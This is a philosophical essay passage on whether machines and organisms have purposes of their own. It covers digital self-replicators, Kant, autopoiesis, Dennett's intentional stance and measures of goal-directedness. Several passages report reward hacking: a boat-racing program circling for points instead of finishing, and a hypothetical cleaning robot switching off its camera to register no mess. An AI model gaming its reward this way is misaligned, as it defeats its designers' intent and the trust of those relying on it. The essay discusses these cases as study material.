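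In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task for the programs. They spread 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes over 32 grids and gave each grid its own polynomial to calculate. The programs ran on a simulated Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. Before each possible pairing, the computer tested a program on three numbers. Passing raised the program's chance of being paired from 0.3 to as much as 1, with slower programs gaining less. The computer did not copy programs that passed, so one that could calculate but not copy itself would eventually be overwritten.

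The earliest copiers took up all 32 bytes, leaving no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Copiers that needed only a few bytes then replaced them, and more tasks were solved. With the tasks switched off, the compact copiers still replaced the larger ones, but more slowly. When the experimenters removed the Z80's most convenient copying instructions, the programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. Without tasks, that change had not finished after ten million rounds.

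During a test, one of the processor's registers holds the input number, which is zero only one time in sixteen. During a pairing, the register always starts at zero. In a minority of runs, some programs evolved a branch that stopped them early when the register was not zero, which saved time in tests and still let them copy themselves in pairings. The branch evolved because the experimenters had penalized running time, but they did not write it.

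### How much the experimenters built in

One objection is that the experimenters supplied a great deal, starting with instructions that copy bytes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump to a different place in the program. The shortest copier they could write in a variant of it was 25 bytes long. It spread readily when they inserted it, but no copier appeared by itself in billions of executions. Any given 25-byte string turns up at random about once in 10^60 attempts, although other strings might also work. At the other extreme, they devised a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds.

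The experimenters also supplied the interpreter, which reads the bytes and executes them as instructions. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter stays fixed throughout. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such systems with the self-copying patterns that John von Neumann designed on a grid of cells. Those cells follow comparatively simple rules, so the pattern has to include the machinery that builds its copy. A program in the soup only has to get its bytes copied, because the interpreter is already there to execute them.

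These experiments therefore show that copiers need no designer in a world where copying is easy, but not how such a world comes about. Nor do they show that the copiers' functions are really the experimenters'. A microbiologist who leaves a dish of jelly uncovered in the hope of growing mould supplies the jelly and wants the result, but she does not give the mould's parts their functions. The experimenters did assign the programs a purpose when they chose the polynomials and rewarded programs that passed. The programs solved more of the harder tasks when the experimenters copied them automatically instead of leaving them to copy themselves, so the programs' own copying partly hindered that purpose.

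Even so, selection provides functions for *parts*. A copying loop can have the function of copying even if the program has no stake in being copied. The mechanist still has to explain how a program whose parts have functions could come to have a stake of its own.

### What reward selects

Learning can explain behaviour that evolution is too slow to produce, such as a particular cat scratching at a particular door. In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever. Each cat clawed and bit around the box until it happened to open it. Over many trials, the useless movements dropped out and the cat escaped sooner. This kind of learning resembles natural selection because the animal's behaviour varies, the consequences favour some of it, and the animal changes lastingly as a result.

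A few lines of arithmetic can produce purposeful behaviour that the programmer did not specify. Suppose a robot has to make three turns in a maze, and only one of the eight routes leads to its charger. At first it is equally likely to go left or right at each junction. Whenever it reaches the charger, its program moves the probability of each turn it has just made a quarter of the way towards 1. After one success, these probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.625, and the chance of repeating the whole route rises from one in eight to about one in four. After ten successes, that chance is about 92 per cent. The programmer wrote the rule and chose the reward, but did not specify the route and may not know it.

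Several philosophers have extended selected functions to cover this. David Papineau included learning among the processes that can give a state its function, and Fred Dretske argued that conditioning can give a brain state a job because of what it indicates. Justin Garson pointed out that the brain keeps some connections and discards others without copying any, and proposed that this should also count as selection. If they are right, Swampman would begin to acquire functions soon after leaving the swamp, as he learned which of his habits worked.

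Reward selects whatever behaviour earned it, which may not be what the person who chose the reward intended. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average and never finished the race. Its trainers gave it the purpose of winning races, but the circling persisted because it scored points. On a selection theory, scoring points is therefore the function of the circling.

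The boat still differs from Thorndike's cats in the origin of its standard. Food rewards a cat because cats that liked eating left more descendants, so nobody chose that standard. The boat's standard came from people who designed a game and decided to train a program on its score. Whether a trained machine could still have functions of its own, distinct from its trainers' purposes, depends on whether it matters that somebody chose what to reward.

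## The view that only living things have purposes of their own

Some philosophers and biologists accept that feedback and natural selection produce purposes in nature, but deny that either is enough to give a thing purposes of its own. On this view, a thing has purposes of its own only if it has to keep making itself in order to exist, which so far only living things do.

### Kant's tree and watch

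Most later versions of this view start from the contrast Kant drew between organisms and machines in his *Critique of Judgement* (1790). He called a thing a "natural purpose" if it is both cause and effect of itself, and gave a tree as an example. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It also produces itself as it grows, by converting what it absorbs into its own kind of material. Its parts also sustain one another. The tree produces its leaves but depends on them too, and repeatedly stripping them off kills it.

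Each wheel in a watch is there to move the others, but no wheel makes another. A watch does not replace a missing part, repair itself or produce more watches. Kant concluded that a machine has only "moving power", while an organism also has a "formative power" that it passes on to the matter it takes in. He held that every part of an organism is both an end and a means.

Kant distinguished this from mere usefulness. Pines thrive on sand that the sea left behind, but we could conclude that the sea withdrew for their sake only if we already knew that pines had to exist. By contrast, we can see what a tree's leaves are for without asking what the tree is for.

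A watch's parts fit together because a watchmaker had the whole in mind. An organism's parts also fit together, though we know of nobody who planned them, and Kant thought we can make sense of this only by a distant analogy with our own planning. He therefore called the idea of a natural purpose *regulative*, meaning that it guides research but does not establish that nature has purposes. An anatomist uses it when assuming that every part of an animal is there for something. Although Kant doubted that anyone could explain a blade of grass mechanically, he thought it presumptuous to say that nature's mechanism could not be enough to produce one.

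Modern defenders of the view mostly drop this caution. They think biologists can observe the circle of causes Kant described, and that to have a purpose is to be organised that way.

### What a torpedo has to lose

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas used a similar contrast against the feedback theory of 1943. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), he argued roughly as follows:

1. A thing can carry out a purpose without having one.
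2. A thing has a purpose only if success or failure matters to it.
3. Success or failure matters only to a thing that must act in order to go on existing.
4. A torpedo exists just as much in storage as it does on the hunt, but an organism that stops taking in and using matter dies.

On this view, the torpedo carries out the navy's purpose and has none of its own. Jonas thought that the feedback theorists described an animal's senses and muscles but left out the need that connects them. A torpedo loses nothing when it misses, but a cat that keeps missing mice goes hungry.

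The fourth step is not true of every organism. Tardigrades, animals about a millimetre long or less, can dry out, spend years with no detectable metabolism and revive in water. Jonas could reply that a dried tardigrade has no purposes until it revives, or that it has them only because of the life it can resume. Either reply makes the contrast with a stored torpedo less sharp than he suggested. The third step is also open to question, since it is not obvious that only a being whose existence is at risk can care about anything.

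### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave Jonas's contrast a more exact form. They defined a living thing as a network of processes that produces both the components that carry out those processes and its own boundary. They called this *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making". Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others later described the same kind of organisation in terms of constraints. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) draws on both accounts.

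A cell takes in sugar and other materials, changes them and releases waste. A *constraint* is something that steers such a process without being used up in it. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Over a longer time, though, enzymes break down, and something has to replace them. In a cell, other constraints do this:

- Certain enzymes help to make the fatty molecules of the cell's membrane.
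- The membrane keeps the cell's contents concentrated enough for its ribosomes, which build proteins, to work.
- The ribosomes build the enzymes.

If any of the three fails for long enough, the others fail too. Such a set has *closure of constraints*, meaning that each constraint depends on at least one other and helps to maintain at least one other. The cell still needs food from outside. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, but it does not make its wick. Jaeger and colleagues exclude flames and hurricanes because neither makes its own parts.

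Closure answers two questions that selection left open. Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat, whatever its history, because it helps maintain the body that maintains it. Closure also explains why the self-copying programs had no stake in being copied, since they didn't make or maintain the interpreter that ran them. By contrast, a cell that fails to feed itself dies, so the failure seems to be the cell's own.

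For Jaeger and colleagues, an organism should at a minimum do whatever keeps it alive, so a bacterium that swims towards a useless chemical has gone wrong by its own standard. A critic can accept their whole description of the cell and still ask why its survival counts as a success. The circle of constraints explains what causes a cell to last, but calling that lasting the cell's *goal* is a constitutive claim, about what the cell is. We naturally treat survival as the standard, because without it there would soon be no cell to describe, but Kant would have said that this shows only how we have to think about cells.

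### Whether an algorithm could capture an organism

Jaeger and colleagues also claim that no algorithm could capture an organism's agency completely. Their own argument is that an organism has to pick out what is relevant before it can solve a problem. It lives in what they call a "large world", where any number of things might matter and most do not. An algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already fixed the symbols, the permitted steps and what counts as a solution.

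People who hold this view think no algorithm could pick out the relevant features in every situation, because nobody could list all the features that might matter, and the relevant ones have nothing in common from one situation to the next. If a program searches for the best way to narrow its search, that second search needs narrowing too, and so on without end. Rules of thumb do not help, because the program would first have to recognise which rule suits the situation.

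But this regress would paralyse an organism as well, unless something other than searching stops it. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a bacterium tells good substances from bad ones by habits that its ancestors acquired through endless trial and error, with little flexibility and no awareness. Its receptors respond to certain chemicals and ignore nearly everything else. Trial and error can fix what a trained program responds to in much the same way. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that whatever the program picks out is relevant only to the people who trained it. This may be true, but it is a claim about whose goals the program serves, and it would hold whether or not the program ran an algorithm.

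Their other argument comes from the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who developed it from the late 1950s until his death in 1998. Rosen divided a cell's work into metabolism, which turns food into products, and repair, which uses those products to replace the machinery of metabolism. The machinery of repair must also be replaced, and to avoid an endless series of repairers, Rosen let the products of metabolism determine this step too. Every maker in the system is then made by something else in it. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation", using Aristotle's term for what brings a change about, as a sculptor does with a statue. He argued that no algorithmic model of such a system could be complete, because each maker is defined through the others.

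Circular definitions do not defeat a computer by themselves, as a toy version of Rosen's scheme shows. It uses an arithmetic in which only the remainder after dividing by 7 counts:

- *Metabolism* multiplies the food, 2, by the number 3, which gives the product 6.
- *Repair* multiplies this product by the number 4. That makes 24, which leaves a remainder of 3, so repair has restored metabolism's number.
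- *Replacement* looks for the number that gives 3 when multiplied by the product. The answer is 4, so replacement has restored repair's number.

Only the system's food comes from outside, and anyone can do the arithmetic. A defender of Rosen may object that the system did not produce the rules of arithmetic it relies on, but cells also rely on laws of chemistry that they did not produce.

Specialists have raised more technical objections. In 2006 Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued that some of Rosen's central notions are ill defined and that his proof is wrong. A. H. Louie, a former student of Rosen's, defended the proof the following year. In 2009 Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed closure to efficient causation in the lambda calculus, a formal language that computers can execute. Mossio also helped develop the theory of constraints, so one can evidently hold that theory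 without believing that life is beyond computation.

Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion with Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic. The comparison gives their conclusion little support. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, yet every one of those programs is an algorithm. So organisms might still be computational even if no algorithm could answer some questions about them. Jaeger and colleagues say that their claim is more fundamental, because it concerns what we can explain as well as what we can predict. In their view, organisms cannot be completely formalised at all, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are computable. But nobody has completely formalised a torpedo either, since that would mean including the rust on its casing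 and the currents around it.

The argument therefore does not show that organisms are beyond computation, but Jonas's view does not depend on that claim. A computer might simulate every reaction in a cell without making or repairing any of its own parts, just as it can simulate a fire without burning.

### Motivation and noise

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that organisms and programs differ in their physics. A digital chip treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small random fluctuations make no difference to the program. Living things, Kiefer argues, use such fluctuations to produce their actions. He compares a computer to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends only on the letters' shape, so anything bright would do as well as fire. In an animal, he thinks, changes in the brain's physical *entropy* (how varied or unpredictable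 its states are) simply are changes in what the animal believes and wants. He concludes that programs can store knowledge but cannot really want anything.

He finds support in mathematical models of curiosity and exploration, which often reward a mixture of variety and control. One of them, called *empowerment*, favours situations in which the following quantity is large:

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

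H(S) is the entropy of the states that might come next, and H(S|A) is the entropy that remains once we know which action the agent takes. Suppose a robot stands before four doors and is equally likely to choose any of them. If each door reliably leads to a different room, the robot's next location has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing its choice removes all of that uncertainty, so the difference between the two entropies is 2 bits. If the doors lead to the four rooms at random, knowing its choice removes none of the uncertainty, and the difference is 0. A digital program can maximise this quantity too, but Kiefer thinks that would only simulate motivation, and that real motivation requires the variety to come from the physics of the agent itself.

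The bacterium seems to fit Kiefer's account, because its tumbles come at random moments and its search depends on them. But cells also suppress noise. The enzymes that copy DNA, for instance, remove most of their mistakes. And a program can take its random numbers from electrical noise in a chip. Kiefer mentions a suggestion that this would be a first step, but thinks that in living things the variability is present throughout the system. He would still have to explain why this variability makes a motive more one's own, since a man whose arm jerks at random doesn't want things any more than a man whose arm is steady does.

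Kiefer also argues that because programs lack real motives, we should expect *reward hacking*, in which a program earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for registering no mess might switch off its camera. But the boat-racing program circled simply because that scored more points, and random fluctuations in its hardware would not have given it a reason to finish. Kiefer points out that people do something similar when they take drugs, but he thinks a person can have grounds for stopping, whereas a program that only maximises reward has none.

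### Ends that harm whoever has them

Addiction and some normal animal behaviour are difficulties for the view that a creature's own purposes all serve its survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually tears its own abdomen and dies. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. Natural selection easily explains both behaviours, but neither helps to maintain the animal that does it. Even a healthy ovary does little to keep its owner alive. Some defenders of closure reply that an ovary helps to maintain an organisation that continues from parents to offspring, but then the self that the ovary serves is no longer the individual animal.

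Human beings also choose ends that have nothing to do with survival or reproduction. A woman on hunger strike for the release of a prisoner may die achieving her goal, but the goal is as much her own as any could be. Jaeger and colleagues can allow this, since they call staying alive only the most basic goal, from which organisms have evolved many others. Kiefer denies that the essence of agency is a drive to preserve oneself whatever the consequences.

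Defenders can therefore make the weaker claim that only a being that has to maintain itself can have purposes, even if those purposes need not serve its survival. In support of this, Jaeger and colleagues argue that a system that could never perish or suffer damage would have no reason to act. But if the hunger striker became invulnerable and no longer needed food, she would presumably still want the prisoner released. A defender could reply that she acquired this wish while she was mortal. That is true, but it makes her purpose depend on her history, and the appeal to closure was supposed to show that a thing's present organisation is enough to give it purposes.

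Need is probably a large part of what caused creatures with purposes to exist, but it is less convincing as an account of what having a purpose is.

### A boundary or a slope

Kant's watch could not repair itself, but we can easily imagine a factory on the Moon that mines its own ore, makes its own tools, and replaces its robots and the computers that control them as they wear out. Its constraints would maintain one another much as a cell's do. It would be odd to deny that the factory has purposes merely because people built it, since a bacterium that chemists assembled from scratch would still be trying to feed itself.

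*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) classes AI systems with Aristotle's artefacts, which, as artefacts, have no internal source of change. A wooden bed, for example, burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. The factory does not fit this description, because it would rebuild itself *as* a factory. If closure is what matters, the factory has purposes of its own, and "only living things" has to mean "only things organised in a way we have so far found only in living things".

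López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, accept this consequence. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) has a subtitle that rules out proper artificial agents now and in the future, but López-Díaz and Gershenson think that closure could exist in any suitable material. In their view a language model on its own lacks it, though the model could be one component of a larger system that has it. They also separate four conditions that other writers often run together:

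- *Autonomy*: the system maintains the constraints it needs in order to continue.
- *Goal-directedness*: it tends to compensate for disturbances in ways that keep it going.
- *Agency*: it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in advance, using an internal organisation that it maintains itself.
- *Open-endedness*: it can change what it is able to sense, do and treat as important.

The title refers to the different speeds at which a cell's parts act, wear out and get replaced. A diagram of closure shows every part at once, but a real cell achieves closure only by continually replacing parts, so what it does now affects whether it can continue later. López-Díaz and Gershenson see this as a primitive form of anticipation.

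They also propose tests, such as disabling a constraint to see whether the system restores it. One of their measures concerns "interpreters", parts such as receptors that turn signals into useful responses. They weight each interpreter by how much the system's survival depends on it. The score is the share of the total weight that belongs to interpreters that the system maintains itself and that prove necessary when someone disturbs them. A robot that needs four equally important interpreters but can make only one scores 0.25, while a bacterium should score close to 1.

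López-Díaz and Gershenson do not claim to have validated this measure, and its result depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If we count the robot's repair crew and suppliers as part of the system, the score rises to 1. They therefore ask investigators to declare the boundary beforehand and to check whether the result holds for other plausible boundaries. This is sensible, but it means closure alone cannot determine which system has the purposes.

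The biologist Michael Levin and Daniel Dennett had argued for degrees of agency on other grounds in *Cognition All the Way Down* (2020). They thought cells and tissues can have goals without understanding them. Levin's laboratory had found that tadpoles with misplaced eyes and jaws often still grow into frogs with largely normal faces, because the parts move by unusual routes until they are roughly where they belong. A fixed set of movements would have produced a deformed frog. Someone who accepts closure can say that the goal belongs to the whole animal, since a face does not keep itself alive. But the frog's cells do much to keep themselves alive, so by the same standard they should have purposes too.

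Jaeger and colleagues see a sharp break between living things and everything else. This is hard to reconcile with how life probably began, through chemical systems that maintained some of their own constraints and depended on their surroundings for the rest. Viruses still depend on a host's machinery to reproduce, and some bacteria that live inside insects have lost genes for parts of their own protein-making equipment. Complete closure might still mark a boundary, but it would be strange if a bacterium had no purposes until its last missing enzyme was replaced.

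The two sides can both accept degrees and still disagree, because they are grading different things. Levin and Dennett mostly ask how flexibly a system reaches its goals, although they too treated self-preservation as one of an agent's basic tasks. Defenders of closure ask how far a system makes and maintains itself. A chess program does very well by the first standard but does not make or maintain itself at all. A yeast cell is only modestly good at solving problems but makes nearly all of itself.

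## The view that purpose is a pattern seen by an interpreter

A chess program makes none of its own parts, but its opponents do well to assume that it wants to win. Daniel Dennett built a general theory of belief and purpose on facts like this. He held that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them. It need not be alive or contain any particular kind of part.

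### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett called his methods of prediction "stances". From the *physical stance*, we predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, as when we calculate how a rock will slide down a slope. From the *design stance*, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as designed. People use computers this way without knowing anything about circuits, although the method would fail for a computer dropped into liquid helium. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

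Dennett's rule for working out a thing's beliefs is to assume that it knows everything relevant to its interests that its experience has shown it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) illustrates this with a group discussing AI in a pub while a football match is on television. The members who care about football will probably know the score, and the others will probably remember more of the conversation.

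The intentional stance saves a lot of work at some risk of error. With it, anyone can predict that a man will duck when a brick comes at him. To predict this from physics, we would have to trace the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from there to his muscles, which nobody could do in practice.

The stance does not help with everything. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a falling stone. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give us the path directly. This is a fair answer to Taylor, who asked why the bottom of the hill isn't a rolling stone's goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well is a much better candidate,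 because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a full description of the program, which would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

Dennett denied that any further test separates things that really have beliefs from things we merely treat as having them. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict our behavior from physics alone and would find us as simple as thermostats. He thought they would still miss something objective if they never noticed the regularities that we describe in terms of beliefs and desires.

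### Why a summary can be true

One could accept that the stance is useful and still think that the beliefs and desires it attributes are convenient fictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied with an example. Ten rows of ninety dots each alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, forming vertical bars. Sending someone the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer. If nine dots are wrong, we must also list those, at about ten bits each, and the message is still far below 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the best code for the errors needs about 730 bits. If half are wrong at random, the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

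His larger example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. One rule determines the state of each cell at the next step. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. Anyone can predict the whole future of the grid without error by applying this rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, reappear a little further along the diagonal every four steps. People naturally describe a glider as moving, even though no cell ever moves.

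In principle, someone could assemble gliders and other such groups of cells into a computer of about ten trillion cells and have it play chess. An observer who realised this could predict much of what the grid would do by working out White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction could fail if the program played badly or a stray glider damaged the machine. Dennett thought that such a large reduction in calculation is possible only because the pattern is there.

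Dennett also thought that such patterns have causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take the sign to mean matters more than the colour of its letters. Their belief therefore makes a difference to the crowd, much as List and Menzies said an intention makes a difference to an arm's movement.

This standard excludes some popular systems of interpretation, such as astrology. Astrologers claim to see elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett observed that people make money by selling those patterns and never by betting on them. Jerry Fodor wanted a stricter standard, under which beliefs are real only if the brain contains corresponding structures. Dennett replied that a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and that a brain could follow good rules of thought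 in the same way.

### A robot that shoots at blue

The blogger Scott Alexander showed in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) that a useful summary can also fail. His robot moves forward a little at a time and sweeps a camera across the scene. Whenever the blue in the image passes a certain level, it stops, fires a laser at that spot and moves on. Anyone watching would conclude that it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

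Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a blue hologram. On every visit, the robot fires at the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that inverts colours, the robot does nothing to prevent this, and from then on it shoots at yellow things. Alexander imagines adding a module with human intelligence that cannot read or change the program. The module might conclude from the robot's behaviour that its goal was to destroy blue things, and be horrified to find itself shooting at yellow ones, but the program would run as before. No line of the program states a goal. Alexander concludes that the robot carries out behaviours without maximising or minimising anything, and that the goal of destroying blue things belonged to the people who built it.

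We could amend the goal to fit the robot's behaviour by saying that the robot wants less of whatever its camera currently registers as blue, with an exception for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. The amended goal fails Dennett's standard because it is hardly shorter than the program, so it compresses almost nothing. *E. coli* swimming towards a chemical it cannot use resembles the robot in front of the hologram.

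The example does not show that goals are always illusions of this kind. Another robot might take off the lens, or learn to allow for it, and switch off the projector. Its program would have to be far longer, yet we could predict all of this by saying that it wants less blue. Dennett, whom jbkjr quotes, made a similar point about thermostats. With different connections, a simple thermostat could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are only loosely about temperature. As we give it more ways of detecting and controlling temperature, it becomes harder to interpret it as doing anything else.

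In the discussion of Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagined a robot that behaves just like the original but chooses its actions by their expected results. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. Someone who thinks only the second robot has a goal cannot be relying on behaviour alone.

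### Comparing goals with rules

A hypothesis about a goal can compete with other hypotheses if each of them gives a probability to what the system does next. Suppose that something on a square grid can move in four directions, and makes ten moves in a row towards a target on its right. "It seeks the target" gives each of these moves a probability of 0.9, allowing for some mistakes, and "it moves at random" gives each a probability of 0.25. For all ten moves the probabilities are:

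- Seeking the target: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35
- Moving at random: 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

The moves are about 366,000 times more likely if they were aimed at the goal than if they were random. Even someone who began by thinking random movement a thousand times more likely should now think pursuit of the goal about 366 times more likely.

But the rule "always move right", with the same allowance for mistakes, also gives the ten moves a probability of 0.35. To tell the rule from the goal, someone has to move the target, say to the left. The goal hypothesis then gives each move to the left a probability of 0.9, while the rule gives it about 0.033, a third of the 0.1 left over for mistakes. Each move to the left therefore favours the goal by 27 to 1, and three favour it by nearly 20,000 to 1. If the thing keeps going right, the odds shift just as quickly towards the rule.

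Orseau and colleagues worked out a general version of this comparison and tried it on a simulated triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. On their "device" hypotheses, the triangle follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. There are more than 100 trillion such tables. On their "agent" hypotheses, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. They gave the two groups equal odds at the start and averaged over the hypotheses in each. The probabilities they report imply these odds:

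| Path of the triangle | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is strong evidence of an agent because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. A table with the rule "turn right at a wall" described its path well without giving it a goal, such as avoiding walls.

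MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the comparison into a single number. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To test whether it wants cheese, they consider cheese-seekers of every level of skill. For each level they take the model that behaves as randomly as that level allows, so as to assume nothing else about the mouse. They then choose the model that predicts the mouse best, which here goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The measure is that model's average log probability for the mouse's moves, minus the score for guessing at random:

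(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its movements equally well. Nothing can score above 0 for an outcome that it cannot affect. In a further experiment, when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as reaching the goal, the best possible behaviour scored lower, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

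The score also depends on which variables the investigator considers. If a system's own actions may count as its goal, every perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score, so measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would tell us little. A system can also look highly goal-directed in familiar conditions because a spurious goal predicts its behaviour there, as "less blue" does in a room without holograms. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

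Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied to jbkjr with a related objection. Shah argued that if attributing a goal to a system has predicted its behavior in every situation so far, that alone gives no reason to expect it to do so in a very different situation. jbkjr answered that we can require the attribution to keep working in new situations, but agreed that we would need to know something about how the system works before expecting that.

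### Whether there is one right answer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. They argue partly that goals can always be specified more finely. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also object that the usual models treat everything around an agent as if it made no decisions. When two mice each choose based on what the other might do, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. They are equally doubtful about searching for goals inside a network.

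We can answer some of these questions by experiment, for example by feeding the mouse beforehand or replacing the cheese with something else. A calculation too large to carry out may still have a right answer. But an experimenter has to decide which distinctions to test, and there will always be others left untested, as there were with the frog that snaps at small dark things.

Orseau and colleagues' results show how much depends on the choice of hypotheses. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Its path was strong evidence for an agent when they allowed agents to change goals, but strong evidence for a device when they didn't. Similarly, OpenAI's boat circling in its lagoon looks like a device to someone who thinks only of finishing the race, and like an agent to someone who considers that the goal might be to score points.

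In 2025 David Abel and colleagues concluded that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They started from conditions for minimal agency like those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and argued that whether a system meets each condition depends on the observer's choices. For example, a thermostat controls a heater if we draw the agent's boundary around the thermostat alone, but if we draw it around both, the heater is part of the agent.

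Something can depend on a frame of reference and still be real. If a woman walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train travelling at 100, her velocity is 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Neither is her true velocity, but once we choose a frame there is only one right answer. Purpose seems to be relative in a similar way. Given a set of hypotheses, their starting odds and a record of behaviour, arithmetic determines how strongly the record favours a goal, and an observer can get the answer wrong.

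The comparison has limits. We can always convert a velocity from one frame to another, and passengers and bystanders will agree about whether the woman reaches the dining car. Donald Davidson thought rival interpretations of a person were like this, and compared them to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett disagreed. He imagined two people interpreting a woman called Ella, each dismissing as noise some of what the other explains. They may predict her behaviour equally well overall and still disagree about whether she will kill herself, so no formula could convert one interpretation into the other. Dennett thought that in such a case nothing deeper would settle which of them had described her real beliefs.

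Such ties are possible, but probably rare. Interpreters can ask Ella questions and see what she does in new situations, and each result may count against one of their interpretations. Observers who prefer different descriptions can still agree about whether a mouse turned round when someone moved the cheese. It therefore seems reasonable to be more of a realist about goals that keep predicting behaviour through many such changes than about goals that fit only one set of conditions.

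Alex Flint, who has written about the foundations of AI, warns against mistaking the agent model for reality. The model treats an agent and its environment as separate things that exchange observations and actions, and it leaves out the physical machinery that does the agent's computing. Flint accepts that the model works very well, but he thinks that people who use no other will confuse its features with features of the world, much as an engineer might forget that a real refrigerator is not an ideal heat pump. He recommends using other models of the same things too. He also worries that people who believe they are agents of this kind will build machines that actually fit the model.

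### Who interprets the interpreter

Critics of Dennett's view object that interpreting is itself purposeful. If I have purposes only because someone interprets me as having them, then my interpreter must have purposes too, and so needs another interpreter, and so on without end. It doesn't help to say that I interpret myself. jbkjr suggests we do this, with one part of the mind treating the rest as an agent, but the interpreting part then seems to need its own purposes first.

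Dennett's definition of a real pattern stops the regress, because it requires only that a shorter description exists, not that anyone has found it. Gliders would cross the grid even if nobody had noticed them. Similarly, sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. On this reading, animals were seeking food long before there was anyone to interpret them, and natural selection later produced creatures that could.

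A smaller difficulty is that many regularities in behaviour, including the orbits of planets, allow a shorter description, but only some of them are purposes. For Dennett, a pattern of beliefs and desires is one in which a thing does roughly what it *ought* to do, given what it ought to believe and want. Orseau and colleagues' calculation shows that a computer can apply such a standard without having any purposes, but they supplied the standard themselves when they defined an agent as something that heads for its goal by the shortest route. A critic in McDowell's tradition will say that Dennett has assumed rather than explained the difference between going right and going wrong. Dennett can reply that natural selection favours creatures that reason well, which explains how creatures come to meet the standard but doesn't answer the critic's question of what makes it a standard.

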